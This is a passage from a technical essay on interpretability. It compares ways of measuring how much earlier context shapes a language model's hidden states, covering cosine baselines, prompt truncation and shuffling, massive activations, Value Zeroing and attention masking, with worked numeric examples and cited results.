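The geometry is sound, because the squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. Whether it is also the share of information depends on what the ablation does. Suppose the 100 pieces are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If truncation deletes 19 of them without replacing them, the full and truncated vectors have lengths 10 and 9, and their dot product is 81. The cosine is 0.9 and its square is 0.81, the share of pieces that remain, so the team's reading is exactly right in this case.

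If truncation instead replaces the 19 pieces with 19 unrelated ones, both vectors have length 10 and the cosine is 0.81. The cosine then equals the share of pieces the two vectors have in common, and squaring it would give 0.66, which is too low. A measured cosine of 0.9 would mean that 90 of the 100 pieces were shared. Truncation probably removes some pieces and replaces others, because attention shifts to the remaining tokens.

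The pieces must also be about the same size. If one piece has length 20 and stays unchanged, while truncation replaces the other 99, each of length 1, the cosine is 400/499, or 0.80, although only one piece in 100 is unchanged. Squaring the cosine also removes its sign, so a centred cosine of −0.9 would count as 81% shared, just as 0.9 would.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses the squared cosine as an explained share in a setting that suits it better. The paper predicts part of a word's hidden state from the state of the token before it, then compares the prediction with the actual vector. At the deepest layer, context explained between 8% and 21% across six models. The paper also repeats the comparison with mismatched items to show what share would arise without a real match. For truncation, the squared cosine is probably safest as a reminder that a cosine of 0.9, whose square is 0.81, is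 further from 1 than it looks.

### What counts as nearby

A reader who commented on the team's results argued that their graph showed no specialisation by distance, because the curves for five and ten tokens of context rose and fell almost together. If early layers handled the nearest text first, the commenter reasoned, the two curves should drop at different depths. Instead, the model seemed to take in tokens up to five back, five to ten back and more than ten back over the same early layers. The sharper drop with only the current token showed that close context matters a lot, but not that the model uses it before more distant context.

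A team member replied that five and ten tokens are both short-range, since they usually fall within the same sentence. The hypothesis was that early layers make less use of text a hundred tokens back, and parallel curves are consistent with that. The commenter accepted that the parallel curves would then provide little evidence, but asked why the graph didn't include longer truncated prompts.

Truncating the prompt to its last ten tokens removes the eleventh token from the end as well as the five-hundredth, so the experiment can't show whether the early change came from the previous sentence or the previous page. Also truncating to 20, 50 and 100 tokens would have helped to distinguish between them.

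### Full stops that become resting positions

The team suggested that punctuation may also have low similarity for a reason that has little to do with lost information. When nothing in the text is useful to an attention head, the head often puts its weight on a token that contributes little, usually the first one. The team calls such a token a resting position, and others call it an attention sink. Google DeepMind found that heads in Pythia 2.8B that normally attend to an athlete's name fell back on the start token or an early newline.

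Resting positions tend to have very large hidden states. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, mostly feed-forward ones, add extreme values to a few coordinates of a few tokens. These values stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, where later additions to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Blocks near the end then cancel them by adding the opposite values.

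Truncation can change which token receives these extreme values. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) follows the eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through several models. The extreme values appear mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop, while the values at the second full stop are ordinary. If we cut the text to its last four tokens, "Winter is cold.", the second full stop becomes the first in the prompt and may turn into a resting position.

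This could drastically lower the cosine. If the state is (1, 2, 0) in the full text and (1, 2, 300) after truncation, the cosine is 0.007, even though the first two coordinates are unchanged. Once a late block subtracts the 300, the cosine returns to 1.

This explanation probably doesn't account for the low similarity of punctuation right after layer 0. Sun and colleagues found that the affected tokens have ordinary magnitudes until an early block adds the extreme values, in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh of Qwen3 8B. If Pythia behaves similarly, resting positions could lower the similarity from some later layer onwards, but it was already low after the first layer.

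Resting positions can also distort mean-centring for every other token. If one token in 200 has a value of 300 in some coordinate and the rest have 0, the average is 1.5. Subtracting it gives all the ordinary states −1.5 in that coordinate, which makes them look more alike. In the earlier example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) would become (1, 2, 0, −1.5) and (1, 0, 2, −1.5), and their cosine would rise from 0.20 to 0.45. The average should therefore exclude such tokens.

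### Later evidence on when context enters

The commenter also suggested checking directly how far back attention heads attend. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by computing the share of attention that went to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens in several model families, including Pythia. Heads in early layers strongly favoured nearby tokens, and this preference weakened with depth. They also identified a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that carries information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token. This fits the team's hypothesis well.

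However, some of the trend may come from resting positions, which are tokens that receive attention whether or not they hold useful information. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that in LLaMA2-7B, most attention from layer 3 onwards goes to two tokens with extreme activation values. When these tokens are far back in the prompt, nearby text receives a smaller share of attention, even if the heads get no useful information from distant text.

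*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports the opposite trend using word conductance, which estimates how much of each word's influence on the prediction passes through a given layer. The weight on the most recent words increased with depth, and each layer's pattern was almost the same across eight texts and a scrambled one. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because attention measures how heavily a head weights each position, while conductance measures what affects the next token. A late layer could spread its attention widely while the prediction still depended mostly on the last few words. This would also fit the team's guess about the rise in similarity at the end of the network.

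*The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* gives stronger evidence that some context enters at the very start. It tested how easily a context can be confused with others that end in the same token, using 40 contexts for each of 50 common final tokens. If the state after the first layer depended only on the final token, all 40 contexts would share one state, and on average half of the alternatives would compete with the right match, the context's own last-layer state. The fraction was below half in Qwen2.5-1.5B, as reported earlier, and only 0.253 in Gemma-7B. By cosine, the right match was closer than the average alternative from the first layer in all six models tested. The test does not separate nearby context from distant context, so it does not show how far back this early mixing reaches.

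In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested up to which layer a model still needs its earlier tokens to answer, which none of these measurements shows. They replaced the states of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer with random vectors of the same length, leaving the current token's state unchanged. If the answer stays the same, the current token's state must already hold most of the information needed to produce it.

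In a test on the capitals of countries, replacing the states in roughly the last 30% of layers did not reduce the accuracy of three 32-layer models, but replacing them in early layers reduced it almost to chance. Replacing the state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt made the models answer "Paris" when the swap was in early layers, but they still answered "Rome" when it was in the last third of the layers.

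Earlier tokens therefore still mattered well beyond layer 10, where the similarity levelled off in Pythia. These were different models and a narrow task, but the athlete study suggests the same. In a prompt ending "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Google DeepMind found that heads in layers 16 and 21 were among the most important for bringing the sport to the final token. The surname is only four tokens back, so late layers also fetch nearby text, and a flat similarity curve doesn't mean that attention has stopped bringing in information from earlier tokens.

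The depth at which earlier tokens stop mattering also varied by task and model. On questions about a paragraph, Llama2-7B tolerated random states from about layer 25, but Mistral-7B and Yi-6B never fully recovered their normal accuracy. On single-digit sums, a model trained for mathematics tolerated random states only in the last 10% of its layers. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention from a chosen layer onwards, that model's accuracy on the sums fell to chance whichever layer they chose.

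## Shuffling thousands of earlier tokens

Truncation shortens the prompt, which can by itself change the final token's state. Shuffling an early stretch of the prompt avoids this problem because it keeps every token and doesn't move the tokens after the stretch. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, used shuffling to compare how strongly text thousands of tokens back affects different kinds of language model.

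They split each text into a long prefix and a short suffix, then ran the model on the original text and on a copy with some or all of the prefix tokens shuffled. They compared each suffix token's hidden states in the two runs. The shuffled stretch is the span, and each suffix token serves as a final token, as in the truncation experiment.

### Subtracting the similarity of unrelated states

Sun and Hsieh call their score anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity:

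calibrated score = S − A

S is the average cosine similarity between a suffix token's state after the original prefix and the same token's state after the shuffled prefix. The baseline A is the average cosine similarity between the states of two different suffix tokens picked at random. A high score means that shuffling the prefix changed the suffix tokens' states little.

Their example is a token whose two states have a similarity of 0.95. If unrelated states have an average similarity of 0.30, the score is 0.65, so the token's two states are far more alike than chance would make them. If the average is 0.99, the score is −0.04, which suggests that the two states are unusually different.

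The −0.04 is only an illustration, and real data could hardly produce it. The baseline comes from a pool of original and shuffled states. If the pool contains equal numbers of each, the score can't be further from zero than 1 − A. With A at 0.99, all the states lie so close together that S can't fall below 0.98, and the score must be between −0.01 and 0.01. A model with a high baseline will therefore score near zero regardless of how shuffling affects its states.

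Negative scores still occur, partly because the pool mixes original and shuffled states. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between two original states, 0.9 between two shuffled states, and 0.5 between an original state and a shuffled one. About half of the random pairs are of the same kind, so A is 0.7 while S is 0.5, and the score is −0.2. In this case shuffling has moved every state in the same direction, perhaps only because the text now looks odd, and we can learn little from the score about any particular content.

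Researchers still use random pairs as a baseline. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) samples 10,000 pairs per layer and also reports the length of the average state divided by the average length of the states. If all the states have the same length, the square of that ratio is almost exactly A, so A can be estimated without sampling pairs.

### Ten models on the same books

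Sun and Hsieh trained six models of about 0.5 billion parameters on the same web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens:

- Two were transformers, one with rotary position encoding and one with ALiBi, which lowers attention to a token the further back it is.
- Mamba-2 and mLSTM were recurrent, meaning that they carry a running memory along the text and have no attention.
- Griffin and HybridMamba were hybrids that combine recurrent layers with some attention.

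They added four Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They tested mainly on 100 public-domain books, using about 100,000 pairs of states to estimate S and 500 million pairs to estimate A. They read the residual stream just after each layer's attention or recurrent block, so it doesn't include that layer's feed-forward output.

They shuffled the first tenth of the prefix, then the first two tenths, and so on up to the whole prefix. The table gives some of their results. The last column, added here, is the calibrated score divided by 1 − A, the highest value the score could have had.

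| Model | S, first half shuffled | S, all shuffled | A, all shuffled | Calibrated score, all shuffled | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, rotary | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.035 | 0.53 |
| Transformer, ALiBi | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.263 | 0.78 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.999 | 0.836 | 0.227 | 0.609 | 0.79 |
| mLSTM | 0.996 | 0.811 | 0.283 | 0.527 | 0.74 |
| Griffin | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.716 | 0.123 | 0.43 |
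| HybridMamba | 0.891 | 0.824 | 0.662 | 0.163 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.635 | 0.629 | 0.488 | 0.141 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.849 | 0.325 | 0.524 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.987 | 0.827 | 0.361 | 0.466 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.986 | 0.804 | 0.202 | 0.602 | 0.75 |

Shuffling the first half of the prefix hardly changed S in the recurrent models and the ALiBi transformer. Most of the drop came when the last tenth, next to the suffix, was shuffled too. In Mamba-2, that step lowered S from 0.981 to 0.836. In the hybrids, S fell from the first shuffled tenth onwards, and Sun and Hsieh conclude that hybrids take in the whole context more effectively.

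The Llama 3.1 models behaved like the recurrent ones. Sun and Hsieh suspect that the Llama 3.1 training data included these books or similar ones, so the models depended less on the prefix. Llama 3 8B reacted strongly to the most distant part of text that was longer than it was trained for.

### When the baseline decides the result

When the whole prefix is shuffled, the rotary transformer has the highest raw similarity in the table, which suggests that shuffling affected it least. But its calibrated score is the lowest, which suggests that it was affected most. As a share of the maximum, it ranks in the middle.

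Sun and Hsieh say that the low scores of the rotary models come mainly from a higher baseline. They think these models picked up noise from a prefix longer than any in their training. The small rotary model had stopped working at such lengths, since its perplexity on the suffix was 5,554 with 16,384 tokens of text, against 24.9 for Mamba-2.

The two larger Llama 3.1 base models show a milder version of the problem. By raw similarity, shuffling changed the 70B model's hidden states more than the 8B model's (0.804 against 0.849). The calibrated scores reverse that order, and the share of the maximum restores it, but with a very small gap.

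There is a good argument for dividing S − A by 1 − A. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes each state as a vector that all states share plus an individual part. Suppose these two components are perpendicular and every state has length 1. The shared vector then has squared length A, and each individual part has squared length 1 − A. The cosine between two states is A plus the dot product of their individual parts, so S − A is that dot product, and dividing it by 1 − A gives the cosine between those parts. Under these assumptions, the result is the same as the mean-centred cosine in the truncation experiment. Real states fit them only roughly, but without the division, the score depends on how large the individual parts were to begin with as well as how much they changed.

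This also matters for Sun and Hsieh's other main test. To rule out memorisation of books as an explanation, they made sequences of random tokens in which one 200-token string kept recurring, then shuffled the whole prefix. Between prefixes of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, the score fell from 0.312 to 0.067 for HybridMamba and from 0.350 to 0.128 for Mamba-2. They take a falling score as a sign that the model is detecting the pattern.

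But the calibrated score fell for different reasons in the two models. In HybridMamba, it fell mainly because A rose from 0.598 to 0.798, while S fell only from 0.911 to 0.865. In Mamba-2, it fell because S dropped from 0.901 to 0.626, while A went down slightly. As a share of its maximum, the score still fell clearly in both models, from 0.78 to 0.33 in HybridMamba and from 0.78 to 0.25 in Mamba-2, so the hybrid result probably isn't an artefact of the baseline. Anyone reporting a calibrated score should still report S and A as well, because a change in either can lower it.

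### More influence without better retrieval

Even if the baseline is not to blame and distant text does change a model's states, the model may get nothing useful from that text. Sun and Hsieh tested their models on a simple retrieval task, in which the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. At about 4,000 tokens, HybridMamba found the fact 2% of the time and Mamba-2 found it 20.6% of the time, even though HybridMamba's states changed far more in response to the distant prefix. At 8,000 tokens, both hybrids scored zero. The hybrids also predicted the suffix of a 16,384-token text worse than the recurrent models did, with perplexities of 77.6 and 93.0 against 24.9 and 40.6.

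Retrieval is an imperfect check, since Sun and Hsieh found that models with a strong bias towards recent text did better when the filler was repetitive or the fact was near the question. Still, these results make it hard to interpret a low score as a sign that a model uses context better.

A separate experiment on the rotary transformer gives more direct evidence, because the trained weights stay the same throughout. Rotary encoding has a setting called the base, and a larger base generally makes a token's influence fade more slowly with distance. The model was trained with a base of 10,000, and Sun and Hsieh tried more than 40 larger values. For each one, they measured perplexity and the last layer's calibrated score on 4,000-token texts, shuffling the first half of the prefix. They also measured retrieval accuracy, averaged over four lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

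| Base | Perplexity | Calibrated score | Retrieval at 4,000 tokens | Average retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 801.1 | 0.125 | 0% | 41.5% |
| 75,000 | 90.5 | 0.309 | 11.1% | 39.5% |
| 84,000 | 51.0 | 0.367 | 30.8% | 43.0% |
| 330,000 | 90.6 | 0.388 | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| 400,000 | 107.0 | 0.369 | 1.9% | 8.6% |

Bases of 75,000 and 330,000 gave almost the same perplexity, but average retrieval was three times as high at 75,000. Sun and Hsieh suggest that the calibrated score can explain this, since it was lower at 75,000, where distant text had more influence.

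That works for this pair, but other rows fit badly. Bases of 84,000 and 400,000 had nearly equal scores, but retrieval was 43.0% with one and 8.6% with the other. The lowest score in the experiment was at a base of 50,000, where the model never found the fact at 4,000 tokens, so distant text seems to have moved the states most where the model could not retrieve anything from it. Sun and Hsieh note that more influence from a distant prefix may not help when the prefix contains irrelevant noise.

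### What shuffling leaves in place

Shuffling keeps every token, so a shuffled novel about whaling still mentions whales, ships and harpoons as often as before. If a model used only the prefix's topic, S would stay near 1 and the prefix would look irrelevant, even though deleting it might change the state a great deal. Sun and Hsieh describe their measure as testing for precise structure beyond the general subject matter.

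The structure that shuffling removes includes more than word order. Long words and names often take several tokens, and shuffling scatters these pieces over thousands of positions, so a character's name may no longer appear anywhere in the prefix. A large state change could come from the loss of the plot, the grammar or just the names. Sun and Hsieh propose less disruptive shuffles for future work, such as one that keeps short runs of tokens together.

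Shuffling also affects the baseline, so the ablation changes both terms of the score. Sun and Hsieh shuffled the prefix within larger and larger windows and measured how well an ordinary compression program could shrink the result. In every model, the less compressible the prefix became, the more similar the suffix states were to each other. Sun and Hsieh found the same trend when they sorted unshuffled books by compressibility.

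A therefore varies even within one model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was around 0.2 on the encyclopedia articles of Schulte and Rügamer, but 0.32 on Sun and Hsieh's shuffled books and 0.50 on their 8,192-token synthetic sequences. The choice of vector matters even more. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), the internal memory states of a small Mamba model had an average similarity of 0.9999, whereas Sun and Hsieh got 0.23 from the residual stream of Mamba-2. Baselines are useful only if they come from the same kind of text, ablation and vector as the comparison.

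### A few coordinates behind most of the baseline

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the similarity between unrelated states to a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution, which they did for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed about 97% of it. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another early transformer, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. With five coordinates removed from each layer, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four transformers tested.

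They then set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Zeroing any one of the three coordinates that dominated the cosine in GPT-2's last layer had almost no effect on the predictions. If those three stay the same after an ablation, the cosine similarity between the two states will be close to 1 even if the other 765 coordinates have changed completely.

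Subtracting a baseline would deal with these coordinates if they were constant, but they vary a lot from token to token. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones. The dominant coordinates often responded to full stops and to a token's position, particularly the first position. An ablation that shifts tokens to new positions could therefore lower the cosine for reasons unrelated to content.

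### Standardising the coordinates

The remedy that worked best in their tests was standardisation. For each coordinate, one takes the mean and standard deviation over a large sample of states, subtracts the mean from the value and divides by the standard deviation:

z_i = (x_i − mean_i) / sd_i

Every coordinate then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Mean-centring only subtracts the mean. Suppose the means are (100, 0, 0) and the standard deviations are (10, 1, 1). A prompt has the original state (105, 2, 0), and we ablate it in two ways.

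| State after the ablation | Raw cosine | Mean-centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| (105, 0, 2) | 0.9996 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| (95, 2, 0) | 0.999998 | −0.72 | 0.88 |

The first ablation replaces the value of every coordinate in the state except the dominant one, and only the standardised cosine shows this clearly. The second moves only the dominant coordinate, by one standard deviation. After mean-centring, this looks like a near-reversal of the state, because the dominant coordinate still outweighs the others.

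Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections against human ratings of word similarity. Standardised cosines matched the ratings better than raw ones in every layer of every model except early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied most.

Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes it for tests that use cosines to detect social bias in word vectors.

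Neither method accounts for how the model uses each coordinate. Standardisation weights all coordinates equally, including ones that barely vary and may not matter.

### Newer models

In most newer models, the dominant coordinates do affect next-word prediction. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that each had between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting them all to zero cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen 14B and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 8B, but made almost no difference in OPT-13B and Gemma 9B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

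Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates one at a time, while Macocco and colleagues zeroed the whole group, so their results don't directly conflict. In most of the models, the group pushes the prediction towards very common words such as "the" by about the same amount in every context, and the remaining coordinates override it when another word fits better. Most of what a model takes from a particular span should therefore show up in the remaining coordinates. This is still a reason to standardise, but it would be a mistake to discard the extreme coordinates as meaningless.

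Massive activations, the extreme values found at resting positions, are a different phenomenon because they affect only a few tokens, usually including the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that this moves its state towards a direction that an early feed-forward block greatly amplifies. When they put each vocabulary item in first position, over 98% developed massive activations in all seven models tested. Full stops and newlines can develop them in the same way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

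In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations emerge at one layer in each model, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. From that layer on, the first token's state pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the input. If a researcher measures a token with a massive activation, the cosine in the middle layers will be close to 1 under any ablation that leaves that activation in place.

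One such token can also distort an average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging hidden states over all the tokens of a text gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs. A single token near the start caused this, and the researchers had to leave out the first position.

Standardisation needs the same precaution as mean-centring. In the earlier example, where one token in 200 has a value of 300, the standard deviation would be about 21 even if the other tokens varied by only 1. Dividing by it would shrink the ordinary differences in that coordinate to a twentieth of their proper size.

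This applies to some models more than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. However, Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the first token in Llama-3-8B, so the two studies may have looked at different positions.

Future models may not have this problem. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that normalising each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, with slightly better perplexity. A further change to how attention normalises its input reduced the largest activation to 92. They conclude that massive activations are a side effect of the usual design.

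*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, two small models had a separate, protected channel for producing the answer, and massive activations formed again inside that channel. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made them stronger, which the paper interprets as evidence that they serve a function. The models had at most 290 million parameters and the intervention was different, so this result doesn't rule out removing massive activations by changing the normalisation.

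*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removed residual connections from networks and found that massive activations still arose in early layers but mostly did not spread to later ones. This suggests comparing attention or feed-forward outputs when a massive activation dominates the residual stream.

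## Blocking a token inside the model

Truncation and shuffling edit the prompt, whereas blocking acts inside the model. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) proposed a blocking method called Value Zeroing, which measures how much one token contributes to another token's vector within a single layer.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head averages vectors called values. It computes a value, a query and a key for each token by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with each available key and converts the results into the attention weights. A token's key therefore affects how much attention the token gets, and its value is the content it passes on.

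Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and leaves the queries and keys unchanged. The rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block, runs as usual. The score is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the layer's original and altered outputs for the token of interest. Mohebbi and colleagues repeat this for each token in the text and scale the scores to sum to 1. The scaled scores can be used to rank the tokens, but not to tell whether the text as a whole had much influence.

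Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each, and the three tokens' values are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4). The head's output is (2, 1.5). Zeroing the first token's value gives (0, 1.5), so only that token's contribution disappears. Deleting the token gives (0, 3), because the other two weights double to 0.5 each.

### Two different questions

Mohebbi and colleagues object to removing tokens from the input because removal changes the queries and keys, and with them the attention pattern. The resulting score therefore mixes the loss of the token's content with a redistribution of attention. Under Value Zeroing, the token keeps its share of attention but contributes no content.

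Deleting text from the prompt measures the total effect of its absence through all layers. If a retrieved document were missing, the model would attend to something else, and someone auditing the system usually wants to count that shift as part of the document's effect. Value Zeroing measures what a token contributes in one layer, after the earlier layers have already processed it. By then the target token's hidden state may already contain the relevant content, so a score near zero in a late layer may only mean that the transfer happened earlier.

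*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) gives a small example of how the two quantities differ. Suppose a recurrent model's running memory is 2 after a statement and would have been 1 without it, so the statement contributed 1. The statement also changes how the model processes the following text, so the model adds another 1 to the memory where it would otherwise have added nothing. The final memory is 3 with the statement and 1 without it. Subtracting the statement's own contribution from 3 leaves 2, rather than the 1 the model would have had if it had never read the statement.

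An intermediate option is to edit the input but keep the attention weights of the original run. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) calls this fixed routing, as opposed to dynamic routing, where the model recomputes its attention after the edit. With fixed routing, the loss of content spreads through all the layers, as it does with deletion, but attention can't shift to other tokens.

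### A test where the deciding word is known

Mohebbi and colleagues tested their score on sentences where they knew which word the model should depend on. They took 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests, and used half for fine-tuning and half for evaluation. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for instance, "pictures" determines that the blank needs "do" and not "does". The main model, BERT, chose the right form in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after.

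Across all layers, Value Zeroing gave the deciding word a larger share of the total score than the other methods for measuring how tokens mix. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Multiplying each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector helped a lot, which suggests that the raw weights are misleading partly because models often attend to tokens that pass on very little.

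The high accuracy makes it likely that BERT uses the deciding word, but doesn't show in which layers. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they trained classifiers to read "singular" or "plural" from the blank's vector after each layer, then checked whether the deciding word scored highest in the layers where this was easiest. In the second, they blanked out each input word, measured how far the probability of the right form fell, and compared the drop with the word's score combined over all layers. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

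| Score | Classifier test, before fine-tuning | Classifier test, after | Blanking test, before fine-tuning | Blanking test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention weight × value length | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The classifier test is weaker than it looks. Mohebbi and colleagues note that the classifiers did better with every layer, so any score that rose with every layer would have reached a correlation of 1. BERT also has only 12 layers, too few for the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 to mean much.

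The blanking test is more relevant to reliance because it involves the model's output. Value Zeroing matched it best, but the correlations were modest, at 0.26 and 0.31. Blanking is also the kind of input removal that the paper argues against. If the two methods measure related but different things, a modest correlation is about what we should expect.

The choice of cosine seems to have mattered little here. Mohebbi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used straight-line distance and when they normalised the vectors to deal with the dominant coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel had found. They suggest this is because they compared each token's vector only with an altered version of itself and used the distances only relative to one another. The choice could matter more in a study that interprets the size of a single cosine.

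### From BERT to generative models

All three models in the study (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) are encoders, which read a whole sentence at once and fill in blanks. Their tokens can attend to both earlier and later words, so removing a word can change every other vector in the sentence. In a generative model, the vectors before the removed word stay the same. The objection to removal is therefore probably strongest for encoders.

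Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) applied Value Zeroing to GPT-2 as well as BERT in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* They used Wikipedia biographies with between two and six cues to the person's gender, such as a first name, "actor" or "she", and had the models predict a later pronoun. In BERT, the first cue contributed most to the vector behind the prediction. In GPT-2, the last cues contributed most and the first one least.

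To check whether the output depended on the same cues, Amirzadeh and colleagues replaced a cue's value with its value from a copy of the text with all the genders swapped, and measured how far the probability of the right pronoun fell. The results mostly agreed with Value Zeroing. The exception was GPT-2 with only two cues, usually a first name and a surname, where changing the first name had the larger effect on the prediction. They reported no such exception for Value Zeroing, so the surname seems to have changed the hidden state more, even though the first name is the better guide to gender.

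In larger generative models, Value Zeroing does not clearly outperform other methods. Huang and Chan tested nine ways of scoring words, including random numbers, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When they kept mainly the high-scoring words, Value Zeroing preserved the output almost as well as the best method in one of the models. It scored 0.463, compared with 0.467 for the best method and 0.365 for random scores. When they removed those words instead, its average in the other model was 0.766, slightly below the 0.779 for random scores. These tests let the model recompute its attention, so they measure something closer to the total effect of removal than to what Value Zeroing estimates.

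### Suppressing attention in every layer

A more drastic way to block a span is to stop later tokens from attending to it in any layer. This is usually done by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the head converts them into weights. The span's weight becomes 0, and the other weights increase to sum to 1. In the example above, the output would be (0, 3), the same as after deletion.

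If no later token can attend to the span in any layer, the later tokens get the same hidden states as if the span had been deleted and the remaining tokens had kept their position numbers. This holds for generative models that move information between tokens only through attention. Blocking avoids the shift in position that ordinary deletion causes, but it still redistributes attention, which Mohebbi and colleagues object to.

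The result is quite different if only the final token is blocked from attending to part of the prompt. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. When the question came after the image, blocking the final token's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while blocking its attention to the image had no effect. The image could still influence the answer because the question's tokens had already attended to it and could pass on its content. When the question came first, blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and blocking attention to the question had no effect. Blocking a random span of the same size made almost no difference in either order.

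Attention suppression also doesn't block information that the model carries by other routes. Ramesh tested Kimi Linear, a model that combines attention with a running memory, on conversations containing a record to be forgotten. With attention to the record masked, the model no longer gave the recorded value in any of 40 test conversations. But someone with a candidate value in mind could still use the model's probabilities to distinguish these cases from ones where the model had never read the record, with an AUROC of 0.74. Rerunning the conversation without the record removed every trace of it, as the memory and next-token scores exactly matched those of a model that had never read it. For such models, editing the prompt is a more reliable ablation than masking attention.

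### Blocking parts of a model's own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have used attention suppression to find which steps matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They kept each solution's text fixed, blocked attention to one sentence at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the predictions for each later sentence with and without the block.

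They compared this with a resampling test, in which the model wrote 100 new continuations from a given point, to measure how much more likely a later sentence became when the earlier one was present. The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling is noisy and captures indirect as well as direct effects.

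The fixed text probably explains much of the rest. In one solution, sentence 13 switched to a new approach, converting a number to decimal, and the next few sentences set up the conversion. If we block sentence 13, those sentences stay in place and still make the new approach obvious. If we resampled instead, the model might never write them.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied the method to addition, where the necessary intermediate results are known. The study used three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive training stages and divided 202 written solutions into 5,598 short segments. A segment's importance was the largest average KL divergence that blocking it caused in any later segment or in the final answer.

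Segments that applied a carry from the previous column scored higher in the two later versions than in the earliest one. Most effects were local. In the final version, blocking a segment caused an average divergence of 1.42 in the segment right after it, but only 0.02 in segments at least eleven places later. So the importance score probably reflects mainly what happens in the next step or two.

Divergence could also be large when the original answer became more likely. In the final version, blocking segments in the last fifth of a solution caused an average divergence of 0.49 over the answer's tokens, but made the original answer slightly more probable on average. KL divergence measures changes anywhere in the distribution, including those that favour the same answer.

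### How redundancy hides dependence

On 51 four-digit problems, Dalton then kept the block in place while the models wrote the rest of the solution themselves. Blocking the segment that applied a carry changed the digit in that column hardly more often than blocking a random segment. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the models did not depend on the written carry.

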